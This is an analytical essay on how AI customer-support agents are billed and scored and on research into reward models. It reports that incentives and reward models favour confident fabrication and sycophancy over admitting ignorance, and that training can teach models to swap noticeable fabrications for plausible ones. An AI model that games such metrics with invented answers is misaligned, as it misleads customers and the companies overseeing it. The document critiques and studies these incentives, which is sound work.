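If a customer doesn't follow up within 72 hours, Zendesk has a language model evaluate from the text whether the agent resolved the request satisfactorily. If the model classifies the request as resolved, the conversation becomes a "verified resolution", which uses up part of the client's paid allowance. Otherwise, it becomes a "contained resolution", which is free for the client. Zendesk's earlier rules were looser in places and let it count certain automatic replies to a support ticket as resolutions if nobody had answered within 72 hours.

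The current billing rule is therefore stricter than Fin's. But in May 2026 Zendesk changed the resolution rate that managers see, which used to include only verified resolutions and now includes contained ones too. Suppose 55 out of 100 conversations are verified, 15 are contained, 20 go to operators and 10 are small talk. The rate rises from 55% to 70%, though the agent has done nothing differently. Zendesk said when it announced the change that clients might notice an increase. It also relabelled up to two years of past conversations so that old and new figures would be consistent. Billing now depends on whether the model classifies a conversation as resolved, but a team with a target for the reported rate benefits as much from a customer who gave up as from a verified resolution.

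A model given only the text of a conversation can often detect an unhelpful answer. It is much less likely to detect a false answer that is clear and polite, such as an incorrect statement that sale boots have a 30-day refund period, particularly if the customer replied "perfect, thanks".

Ada tries to deal with this by checking accuracy. It says that a resolved conversation must be relevant, accurate, safe and contained, and that one that avoids a handoff but gives a wrong answer does not count. Lazzaro describes one method of checking accuracy, in which a model estimates the probability that the company's support documents logically imply the answer. Since February 2025 the check has also used other material, such as the company's coaching and the results of software tools.

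This kind of check should catch an invented refund rule, and even a lucky guess, because no document supports either. It won't catch an honest error such as an answer copied from an outdated help page, because the answer matches the page. The judging model makes mistakes too. Ada has acknowledged false positives, in which the model predicted a resolution despite what the user had explicitly said. Clients can report a wrong verdict, but Ada uses their feedback to improve the model and does not change the verdict.

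Ada marks every escalated conversation as unresolved at handoff. A false answer that the check catches and an honest handoff therefore both score zero, so guessing still scores better on average, as it does on the exams that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Atlassian's rule has the same effect. According to *About customer service agent resolutions*, a model judges whether the agent gave a complete answer, and conversations in which the agent says it cannot help do not count as resolutions.

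Other vendors treat some handoffs more leniently. HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* counts a conversation as resolved if the agent shared a source or performed an action and the visitor did not trigger a handoff within 72 hours. By that wording, only handoffs the visitor triggers prevent a resolution, so an agent can still get credit if it shares a help article and then transfers the customer because its confidence is low. The rule also credits bad answers, because negative feedback after the 72 hours does not change the outcome.

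Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* separates handoffs by cause. If a bank's rules send any transfer above $25,000 to a person, the handoff counts as "system intended" and needs no investigation. Handoffs after repeated failures, or at the user's request, go into separate groups. A company could treat ignorance the same way, with a rule that sends questions without a documented answer to an operator. For agents that plan their own steps with generative AI, Microsoft doesn't count a session as resolved if the user goes silent while the agent is waiting for their input. In agents built the older way, a session counts as resolved if the user doesn't respond to "Did that answer your question?"

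Sierra publishes no single definition of a solved problem. It agrees on the criteria for each outcome with the client in advance, and an outcome can be a resolved conversation, a prevented cancellation or a sale. How well the criteria separate true answers from false ones depends on the contract.

### What independent auditors found

Published audits of commercial vendors' resolution rates are scarce, and the closest outside evidence comes from US government agencies. The most detailed is TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), which covers the IRS function that handles unpaid taxes and missing returns. Taxpayers start with a chatbot that gives pre-programmed replies, and some then chat with an operator.

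When a chat ends, the operator records the outcome. The code for success, "resolved or deflected", covers both satisfied taxpayers and those the operator referred to another part of the IRS. Even with that generous definition, TIGTA classed only 46% of 635,684 chats in 2023 and 2024 as resolved. The IRS did not count people who gave up before reaching an operator. Without them, the resolved share is about 58%.

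Neither figure is reliable. The reports contained 22,628 more outcome codes than chats because some operators had entered several codes for one chat, although others had entered none. One report listed an operator as handling 603 chats at once on a system that allows three.

The auditors also examined a deflection claim by IRS officials, who had linked a fall in telephone demand to chatbots. The agency had never analysed how its chat tools performed and could not substantiate the claim. The chatbot did not recognise, or did not adequately answer, 44 of the 53 search terms TIGTA typed into it. It thanked users for answering a short survey, but officials neither collected nor read the answers. The audit shows that a large organisation can expand an automated service for years, and credit it with savings, without knowing how often it solves users' problems. It is not evidence about fabrication,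 because a scripted chatbot does not make up answers.

In *MSP #3*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS's internal watchdog for taxpayers, asked the agency to measure whether its chatbots and voicebots resolve people's issues. The IRS replied that it already surveys users, and the watchdog answered that measuring satisfaction alone would not show why interactions fail.

Telephone figures at the Social Security Administration raise a similar problem. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reported that automation handled 37% of calls and employees 35%, but "handled" refers to who took the call, not whether the problem was solved. Nearly 4 million people hung up on the automated system between May and September before getting help. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) had already noted that it was unclear whether the agency's phone data accounted for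 problems being resolved.

### Call centres and pay for the measurable part of a job

Human operators have long worked under numerical targets, including limits on average call length. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (2005), by Lawrence Brown, Noah Gans and colleagues, examined call records from an Israeli bank and found an oddly large number of calls shorter than ten seconds, because some operators were hanging up on customers to get extra rest. The paper notes that this is not unusual in call centres and often results from incentive schemes that overemphasise short calls or the number of calls taken. It does not establish that the bank's own targets were to blame, but each hang-up lowered the average call length and added to the number of calls taken, and a customer who rang back would have added another.

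Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the general explanation in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They consider a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for a measured part encourages effort on it, but also reduces effort on the unmeasured parts if they compete for the worker's time or attention. Their best-known example is a teacher paid according to test scores, who may drill tested skills and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. Sometimes the employer does best by paying a flat wage.

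In a simplified version of their model, let B₁ be what one more unit of measured work is worth to the employer, and B₂ what a unit of unmeasured work is worth. Let s be the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best payment per measured unit is

B₁ − s × B₂

The worker keeps working until the payment for one more unit only just makes up for the effort, so the payment should equal the unit's value minus the damage it does elsewhere.

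This formula works with the costs from the handoff example, where an extra contained conversation saves a $6 handoff and a wrong answer costs $60. If one in twenty of the extra contained conversations ends in a wrong answer, each is worth an average of $6 − 0.05 × $60 = $3, and some reward for containment makes sense. At one in ten, the average value is zero, and above that the company would be rewarding containment that loses it money. This break-even point is the same as the 90% answer threshold.

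The comparison fits the vendor better than the software, because an AI agent does not get tired or save its effort for other work. The vendor's engineers have limited time, which they can spend on helping the agent find the right document, on helping it recognise when none exists, or on wording that persuades customers to stop asking. When better document search improves accuracy along with resolutions, s is negative. When no document covers a question, more containment can only come from guesses or from customers who give up, and s is close to 1. The vendor charges the same price per resolution in both cases.

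### The case for paying per resolution

Vendors compare this arrangement with older ways of charging for software. With a licence for each user, a company pays even if nobody uses the software, and with a charge per message or conversation, it pays as much for a useless chat as for a useful one. Sierra adds that a vendor that sells operators' licences has a reason not to automate too well, because every problem the AI solves means its client needs fewer operators. With payment by outcome, the vendor isn't paid when the AI fails, so it has a reason to keep improving the product after the sale.

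The arrangement also addressed a worry among buyers. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom recalls that when it launched Fin in early 2023, users hesitated to pay for something that might not work. They can now review the conversations Fin resolved and judge its value. Zendesk (2026) added a table that lists the tickets it has counted as automated resolutions. Its sales material warns that a bot that answers thousands of conversations without truly resolving them is "scaling false success quickly". Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* agrees that paying for verified resolutions aligns the vendor's income with the client's results, though it expresses doubts about other parts of Zendesk's platform.

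Handing a customer to a person doesn't guarantee good service either. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*, TIGTA listened to 200 recorded calls and found that about a quarter of the callers did not receive quality service. Poor service includes more than wrong answers, but a company that counts every handoff as a solved problem makes the same mistake as one that assumes every silent customer's problem was solved.

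Clients can audit resolutions, as the vendors say, and the audit need not be large. If 21% of assumed resolutions are wrong, as in the silence example, a reviewer who checks 50 of them against the company's policies should expect to find ten or eleven errors. The reviewer has to look up the policy, though, because a false refund rule reads as smoothly as a true one. Some buyers do look at their chats. In May 2024, a user in a Zendesk community thread, *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, asked why the count included chats in which "the user just left" with the problem clearly unresolved. Anyone can find that kind of failure just by reading the chat.

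Rare fabrications are harder to deal with. If 4% of assumed resolutions rest on an invented rule, a sample of 50 contains two on average, and about one sample in eight contains none. A manager who finds two might reasonably treat them as ordinary errors. The manager may also have a personal stake in the metric, like the fictional resort director in Salesforce's training course, whose initial goal is to deflect half of all enquiries.

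A client can also leave a bad vendor, but only if it knows which vendor is bad. If the two agents in the silence example came from competing vendors, a client comparing resolution rates would see 71% against 61% and leave the vendor with the more honest agent.

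## Satisfaction ratings: what customers can judge at the end of a conversation

A company that distrusts its resolution rate can ask customers what they thought. The customer satisfaction score, or CSAT, usually comes from a single question. Intercom's *Submit a CSAT rating* lists the choices for Fin as terrible, bad, ok, good and amazing, with room for a comment. CSAT is generally the share of ratings in the top two categories, so if 64 of 82 respondents choose good or amazing, it is 78%. Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters* gives roughly that figure as the industry average for surveys after phone calls and defines world-class service as 85%.

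Customers can judge well enough whether the agent was quick, polite and clear. But they are poor judges of whether an answer was true, because they ask about things they don't know, such as the refund rule on sale boots.

### Who answers the survey

Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* reports that Intercom's clients that use CSAT send the survey after only 39% of conversations, and that 21% of the customers who get it respond, so about 8% of conversations receive a rating. Intercom has a reason to publish low figures, because the article promotes a replacement for the survey. Cisco's *Overview of Auto CSAT*, the help page for a similar product, also describes response rates as low.

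At those rates, 1,000 conversations produce about 82 ratings. If the agent invents a refund rule for 40 of those customers, only about three of them will rate the conversation. Even if all three spotted the mistake and chose "terrible" instead of "good", CSAT would fall only from 78% to 74%. With so few ratings, chance alone can move the score by nine points in either direction.

The customers who respond may not be typical. Cisco notes that responses often come from people with good or bad experiences, and Intercom calls them "the delighted and the furious". In Fin's data, rated conversations with human operators scored 13% higher on Intercom's own quality measure than unrated ones, so satisfied customers seem more likely to respond. Intercom found no such bias in conversations that AI handled alone, so for an AI agent, low response may make CSAT noisy without making it too high.

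### Rating an answer before acting on it

A higher response rate would reduce the noise, but customers would still rate the answer before they had acted on it. A survey at the end of Jake Moffatt's chat with Air Canada's bot would have reached him while he still believed the answer. Some surveys also make it hard for customers to revise a rating if they change their minds. When a client connects Fin to its own software, for example, the rating locks once the customer adds a comment.

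There is little evidence on how well CSAT tracks solved problems. Microsoft reports that call centres with high first-contact resolution have satisfaction scores 30% higher than those that struggle with repeat contacts. This compares whole call centres, and well-run ones may do better on both measures. It also can't show whether customers notice false answers, since a customer who never discovers the error gives a good rating and doesn't call back.

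Intercom's replacement, the CX Score, uses a model to grade every conversation from 1 to 5 for resolution, the customer's mood and the quality of service. Intercom compared it with CSAT at 53 client companies. The model rated operators' conversations about 10% lower than customers had, and Fin's conversations higher. Intercom attributes this to people judging bots harshly, and cites a study in which customers were less satisfied with a chatbot than with a person, whether the outcome was good or bad.

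An equally plausible explanation is that some customers knew Fin's answer was useless, but the model could not detect this from the text. Intercom checked the score against 2,000 conversations that its most experienced support staff had graded by hand. It achieved an F-score of 0.8, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and is 1 at best. But the staff were also grading the conversation, so a fluent false answer could have misled them and produced the same error in the model's score.

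### Trust and reliance when an AI system admits doubt

Under CSAT, premise 2 holds only if honest replies lower customer satisfaction. Many experiments on expressed uncertainty measure other things, such as whether people trust the system or follow its answer, which can change independently of satisfaction.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers, half of them wrong, from a fictional AI search engine. For two of those groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but").

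People who saw the first-person hedge agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges. The hedge raised the share of questions they answered correctly from 63.9% to 72.8%, close to the 74.2% of the group without AI. It lowered confidence in the AI's answers from 3.95 to 3.66 out of 5 and willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91, but beliefs about the system's ability and honesty barely changed. The general hedge had weaker effects, none of them statistically significant, and did not reduce willingness to use the system.

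The wording that helped users most also made them less keen on the product. But the size of the benefit depended a lot on the study's design. Kim and colleagues hedged answers at random, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong, and general caution helped because half the answers were wrong. If a support agent is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

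Hedges are more useful when they match the model's actual confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate how often language models are right, especially when the explanation is long. In an earlier version of the study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), choosing the style of explanation to suit the model's confidence brought people's own confidence closer to the model's real accuracy. It also helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

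The wording of an answer affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's". The format of the warning also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect its errors. A warning about the answer as a whole left people less confident in their own final answers.

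### Satisfaction with true answers, false answers and refusals

The most direct test of satisfaction is in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study showed 599 people 18 general-knowledge questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with an AI system's reply to every question. In four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals, worded "I'm unable to answer that question." Two of those groups also got a reason, either that the AI had found too little information or that the information it found conflicted. Excluding refusals, half the replies were true and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5.

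| Reply | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| True answer | 3.7–3.8 |
| False answer | 3.0–3.1 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 in 18 replies | 1.9 |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 in 18 replies | 1.4 |
| Refusal without a reason, 2 or 4 in 18 replies | 1.2 |

Participants rated the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 and of false ones at about 3.1, so they had some sense of which answers were doubtful, but they still preferred doubtful answers to no answer.

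These ratings can go into the earlier formula for admissions of ignorance, with satisfaction in place of containment. Taking 3.8 for a true answer, 3.0 for a false one and 1.2 for a bare refusal, the answer threshold is

(1.2 − 3.0)/(3.8 − 3.0) = −2.25

The threshold is negative, so guessing always earns a higher average rating than admitting ignorance. An admission would need an average rating of 3.0 just to match an answer that is certain to be false. To raise the threshold to 0.9, it would need about 3.7, which is nearly as high as the rating for a true answer. Even the best refusals in the experiment averaged below 2.0. CSAT counts only the top two ratings, so these averages do not convert into it exactly, but the gap is wide.

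Real customers might rate the answers differently. The participants had nothing to lose if an answer was wrong, and a person who might lose $600 on a fare may value a warning more. But the researchers asked about accuracy after each answer, which probably made participants more suspicious than a customer in a chat would be. Without that question, false answers might have scored closer to true ones.

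One result in the study counts against premise 2. At the end of the session, participants rated the system as a whole for qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Scores from the groups that had seen refusals differed by only 0.09 points from those of the group that had not, which could easily be due to chance. People apparently disliked each refusal but didn't think less of the system because of it.

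Whether that protects an honest support agent depends on whether CSAT is more like the rating of a single reply or the overall score. Most support chats are about one problem. A customer whose only question got a refusal doesn't have 16 other answers to average it with, so the single-reply rating is probably the better guide. The overall score may be more relevant to a company that surveys regular customers once a quarter.

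Ratings also varied among participants. Those with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the ones that did. They also saw less difference in accuracy between true and false answers than other participants did. If customers are like these participants, some of the strongest pressure against admitting ignorance will come from the customers who are easiest to mislead.

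### Clarifying questions can raise satisfaction

Customers respond much better to questions than to refusals. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. It then gave everyone three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one recommended smart lock would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

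The people who answered questions were more satisfied, at 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.9. On this evidence, premise 2 is wrong about questions, at least when the measure is CSAT and the questions are good. But participants had to answer the questions to continue, so the experiment can't show how many real customers would lose patience and leave. The recommendations also followed the preferences people had just given, and this better fit may explain some of the increase.

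The same experiment strengthens premise 1. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations without changes, compared with 39% in the other group. They spent 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 in the other group, and felt less need to double-check it, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. Errors were hardest to catch in the parts the questions had covered. For example, if the assistant had asked whether the customer wanted to install the lock themselves, participants were more likely to miss a wrong delivery date in the part about installation.

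A support agent's clarifying question can therefore raise CSAT whether or not the answer that follows is right. An agent that asks which boots the customer means and then invents a refund rule for them may get a better rating than one that invents the rule immediately.

### Next steps, bad news and queues

The refusals in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were very unhelpful. The experiment did not include a more useful reply, such as a support agent saying that it cannot confirm the rule for sale boots, that it has sent the question to the returns team, and that the customer will have an email by three o'clock. Adding a reason to the refusal raised satisfaction from 1.2 to 1.9, but only when refusals were rare, and a reason does not help the customer get a refund. Nahar and colleagues mention an earlier study by Wester and colleagues, in which people responded better to refusals that informed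 or redirected them than to brief ones.

Research on service representatives gives another reason to expect that offering a next step helps. According to Microsoft, a 2017 Harvard Business Review study of more than 1,400 representatives and 100,000 customers found that direct, take-charge "Controllers" scored higher on satisfaction than sympathetic "Empathizers". An agent can admit it doesn't know the answer and still be decisive about what happens next, but the study didn't test that combination. Its results may equally mean that customers like confidence whether or not it is justified.

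A true answer can also be bad news, as it would have been for Moffatt. Lorikeet, another vendor of support agents, points out that CSAT mixes customers' feelings about a company's policy with their feelings about how the agent behaved. If, for example, 40% of customers give a good rating to a true "no" and 85% give one to a false "yes", raising the agent's accuracy on such questions from 50% to 90% lowers its CSAT on them from 62.5% to 44.5%. Greater accuracy therefore hurts the agent's score, whereas under containment it could at worst make little difference.

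None of these experiments measures how large that effect is in practice. True answers did better than false ones in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, but the questions were general knowledge, and participants lost nothing whichever answer they got.

The rating after a handoff may depend on whether an operator is free. If customers prefer people to chatbots, as the study Intercom cites suggests, an immediate transfer to an operator might well get a higher rating than an invented answer. A transfer into a long queue might get a lower one, even though the agent was equally honest both times. A company that is short of operators could then respond to poor ratings after handoffs by telling the agent to transfer fewer people, even though the long wait caused the poor ratings.

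The effect of a rating also depends on whose score it counts toward. If a company calculates the agent's CSAT only from conversations the agent finishes alone, every handoff removes a difficult case from the average. An agent that hands off whatever it cannot answer would then score better on CSAT and worse on containment. If managers take CSAT as seriously as containment, the higher CSAT would offset some of the penalty for honest handoffs.

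### What customers say they want

In surveys, customers say they want to be able to reach a person, an option that containment discourages. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Half said that service was easier when companies used generative AI, and 87% called it essential to have a way to reach a person. Those unwilling to use AI for support most often said that being able to switch to a person if needed might change their minds. Gartner advises companies to let AI attempt a solution only when its confidence is high.

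Nahar and colleagues' participants sounded just as favourable to honesty when asked about it in general. They gave 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, and 3.7 to feeling reassured when AI systems admit their limits. Yet they rated refusals themselves between 1.2 and 1.9. These results are compatible because people rating the general statement are told that the alternative to refusing may be a false answer. A customer who has just received a refusal sees only that the question is still open, and one who has received a false answer usually doesn't know it.

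*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better results than overconfident wording. This finding need not conflict with the low ratings for refusals, because an agent that answers and says how sure it is still gives the customer something to use.

The 87% figure in Gartner's survey shows that customers value access to a person, which is a reason not to trap them with the agent. It does not show that they would rate an honest handoff above a false answer they believed, since a customer who believes the answer has no reason to want a person. CSAT is therefore most likely to protect customers when the agent is obviously stuck. Gartner notes that people who go through several failed attempts with AI before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again, and those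 who fill in the satisfaction survey can report those failures.

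## Do preference labels penalise uncertainty and questions?

Before a company connects a language model to its help pages, the developer has usually trained it on preference labels, which record people's choices between replies. If those people tended to choose the confident reply, the support agent may already have a habit of guessing, whatever the company later measures.

Raters' dislike of doubt affects a language model only if a reward model learns that dislike and the language model then changes its replies to earn higher scores. Either step can weaken or strengthen the bias, so the trained model's behaviour cannot be predicted from the raters' choices alone.

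### What raters choose

The broadest evidence on raters comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, who looked for patterns in seven public collections of preference labels. Earlier researchers had mostly picked a feature in advance, such as length or politeness, and tested whether raters liked it. Movva and colleagues' method finds the features itself, in three steps:

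1. Software turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one reply's list from the other's. A small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, then describes each difference with about four features out of a possible 32.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and puts the feature into words, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match the network's better than chance would.
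3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning when the two replies are equally long.

In HH-RLHF, a dataset of preference comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, replies that express uncertainty or deflect the question have a win rate 14 points lower than the replies they compete against, so these replies win roughly 43 comparisons in 100 and lose 57.

The preprint, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), lists every feature the method could describe reliably. These are the ones closest to a support agent's choices:

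| Collection | What the reply does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 (not significant) |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
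| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving information | +3 |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4 |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 |
| Reddit | Asks no follow-up questions | −9 |
| LMArena | Answers immediately without asking | −3 |
| LMArena | Asks a question or adds caveats before answering | −4 |
| Tulu 3 | Asks for clarification when information is missing | +4 |

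The first four rows suggest that people dislike doubt when it replaces an answer, but not when the answer depends on the person. The subject matters too. PRISM's organisers encouraged raters to discuss contentious topics, and the raters marked down replies that asserted definitive opinions by 8 points and replies that declined to give any opinion by 14. People may want balance on abortion, but a refund period is a matter of fact, so HH-RLHF and Reddit are probably better guides to customer service.

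The evidence on questions is much weaker. Movva and colleagues describe a consistent dislike of "uncertainty or clarifying questions" in HH-RLHF, but their full list of results is more mixed. Direct advice does better than questions by 7 points, yet replies that ask for clarification instead of giving information also do slightly better than their rivals. Replies with specific details, including targeted questions, gain 6 points. Raters may have objected more to lazy questions than to specific ones such as "Which pair of boots do you mean?" In LMArena, where users of a public website compare models, asking first and answering immediately are both associated with slightly lower win rates, so these two figures can hardly reflect a consistent view about questions. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

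The finding on doubt is a correlation, and uncertain replies may lose because they are also vague or unhelpful. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn to avoid a feature whether or not it caused the raters' choices. The feature also mixes honest doubt with evasion. When they repeated the HH-RLHF analysis with different software for representing text, the closest match was a feature about deflecting questions "by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge". A support agent that says the policy does not cover sale boots, and that it has asked the returns team, is not expressing confusion, but the method might group its reply with replies that do. In HH-RLHF, the features also achieve only 30% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting which reply wins.

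The most serious limit for customer service is that Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. Raters may choose between responses to such questions by correctness, which the method is unlikely to detect. Most questions about refunds and fares have a correct answer. A rater who looked up the policy might well prefer an admission of ignorance to an invented rule, and this analysis could not show that preference.

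The largest effect in LMArena is a 31-point penalty for refusing a request. This is little evidence of how users judge admissions of ignorance, because where the refusal feature is strongest, the model has usually been right to refuse a toxic request and the user has chosen a rival that complied.

### What reward models learn

Those refusals do show how directly a reward model can pick up a bias from labels. Movva and colleagues trained one on LMArena's labels, and it chose the safe reply only 8.9% of the time on a standard safety test, where chance would give 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. This raised the figure to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tasks.

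Early evidence on how doubt is scored comes from *Relying on the Unreliable*, which tested an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The model scored replies to questions about countries' capitals, with different openings such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with added certainty 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86.

Most reward models learn their scores from a formula that links them to raters' choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two replies, then

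chance that a rater chooses A = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores imply that raters would choose each opening 50% of the time. The gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged openings implies that they would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The actual labels show a much weaker preference. In the four datasets used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and in direct comparisons raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. The comparison is rough because the raters were not judging bare openings about capital cities, but the reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated their mild dislike of hedging.

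Raters also chose plain text slightly more often than text with added certainty. That does little to discourage fabrication, because participants in the same study relied on plain statements about as often as on answers that began with "I'm sure". An agent that invents a refund rule can write "You have 30 days" without saying it is sure.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a related bias in reward models, which gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. The paper proposes two changes to training. One adds confidence scores to the reward model's training examples, and the other adjusts each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. Both brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy while keeping performance about the same.

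The bias has survived in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader of a widely used ranking and the OpenAssistant model from the earlier study. They used questions with known answers and wrote each answer in two ways, either "The answer is X" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A good reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible replies in this order:

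right and direct ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five models got the last step backwards, scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a support agent on such scores could therefore reward a confident mistake more than a correct answer with a caveat.

Fein and colleagues also found a cheap way to reduce the bias. A reward model represents each reply internally as a long list of numbers, its activations, before turning them into a score. The researchers averaged the activations for hedged replies and for direct replies to the same questions, and took the difference. This gives a direction, p, that mostly represents hedging. If h is the list for a new reply and p has length 1, the corrected list is

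h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the component of h along the hedging direction, and the model computes its score from what is left. This requires no new rater labels or retraining.

After the correction, all five models penalised hedging less. On questions where a model ranked the plain answers correctly, it still scored direct replies higher than hedged ones, but where it ranked them wrongly, it now scored hedged replies higher. Average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

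Results were more mixed when replies carried a label of low, medium or high confidence. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and the model's accuracy on the question. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, which did best with half the correction. A developer would therefore have to tune the correction for each reward model. Fein and colleagues also did not train a language model on the corrected scores for hedging, so they have not shown that such a model would admit doubt at the right times.

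Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. Developers of several newer reward models curated their data so that replies wouldn't win just for being long. Fein and colleagues found that some of these models now penalise length so much that they score short wrong answers above long correct ones. Similarly, a developer who rewarded every "I'm not sure" could produce an agent that hedges even on simple questions, such as opening hours.

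### How training enlarges a small bias

A 57-to-43 preference for direct replies sounds too small to matter much. The mathematics of preference training shows how it can still change most of a model's replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual aim of such training, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each reply with a probability proportional to

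starting probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose a model that lacks the answer hedges half the time and makes a plain claim the other half. If raters choose the plain reply 57 times in 100, the formula that converts their choices into rewards scores it 0.28 points higher. Training then multiplies the odds of a hedged reply by (43/57)^β, where a larger β means training favours higher-reward replies more strongly. With β = 1, the hedged share falls from 50% to 43%, which matches the raters' choices. With β = 5 it falls to 20%, and with β = 10 to 6%, even though raters chose the hedged reply 43 times in 100.

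Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for any behaviour:

change in the behaviour's share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's replies that show the behaviour. The average of e^(β × reward) is m₁ for replies that show it, m₀ for replies that don't, and Z for all replies. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is greatest when half of the starting model's replies show the behaviour and zero when none do, so this kind of training cannot teach a model to admit ignorance if the starting model never does.

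Honest replies can become less common even if raters catch some fabrications. In the example, suppose that one plain claim in ten is so obviously false that raters would choose the hedged reply over it 99 times in 100. Hedged replies now have the higher average reward, and very weak optimisation would make them slightly more common. With β = 5, however, the obviously false claims almost disappear and the hedged share falls to 21%. The model learns to avoid the fabrications that raters notice, and mostly replaces them with plausible ones.

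The same thing happens if a developer uses the reward model only to choose among finished replies. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N replies and the software sends the one with the highest score. If each reply has a 50% chance of being hedged and hedged replies always score lower, the software sends a hedged reply only when all N are hedged. With four replies, that happens one time in 16.

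Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, not on hedging. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The theorems assume unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, so real training follows them only approximately.

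Sycophancy also matters in customer service, because a customer who writes "I have 60 days, right?" is suggesting an answer. In Fein and colleagues' study, five reward models favoured the user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, since a rater who shares the mistake will tend to reward it. Customers do both when they rate their own chats, for example with a thumbs-up button.

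Direct evidence on trained models supports the same conclusion, although it is older and less controlled. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 2 from different stages of training. The versions without preference training hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while those with it expressed certainty more often than they hedged. When the researchers asked nine models from 2023 to show how sure they were, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

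*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that 11 leading models almost never abstained, even when their instructions raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. Preference labels may not be the main cause, because training that rewards only correct answers also gives no credit for abstaining. However, GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the SimpleQA questions in Kalai and colleagues' tests.

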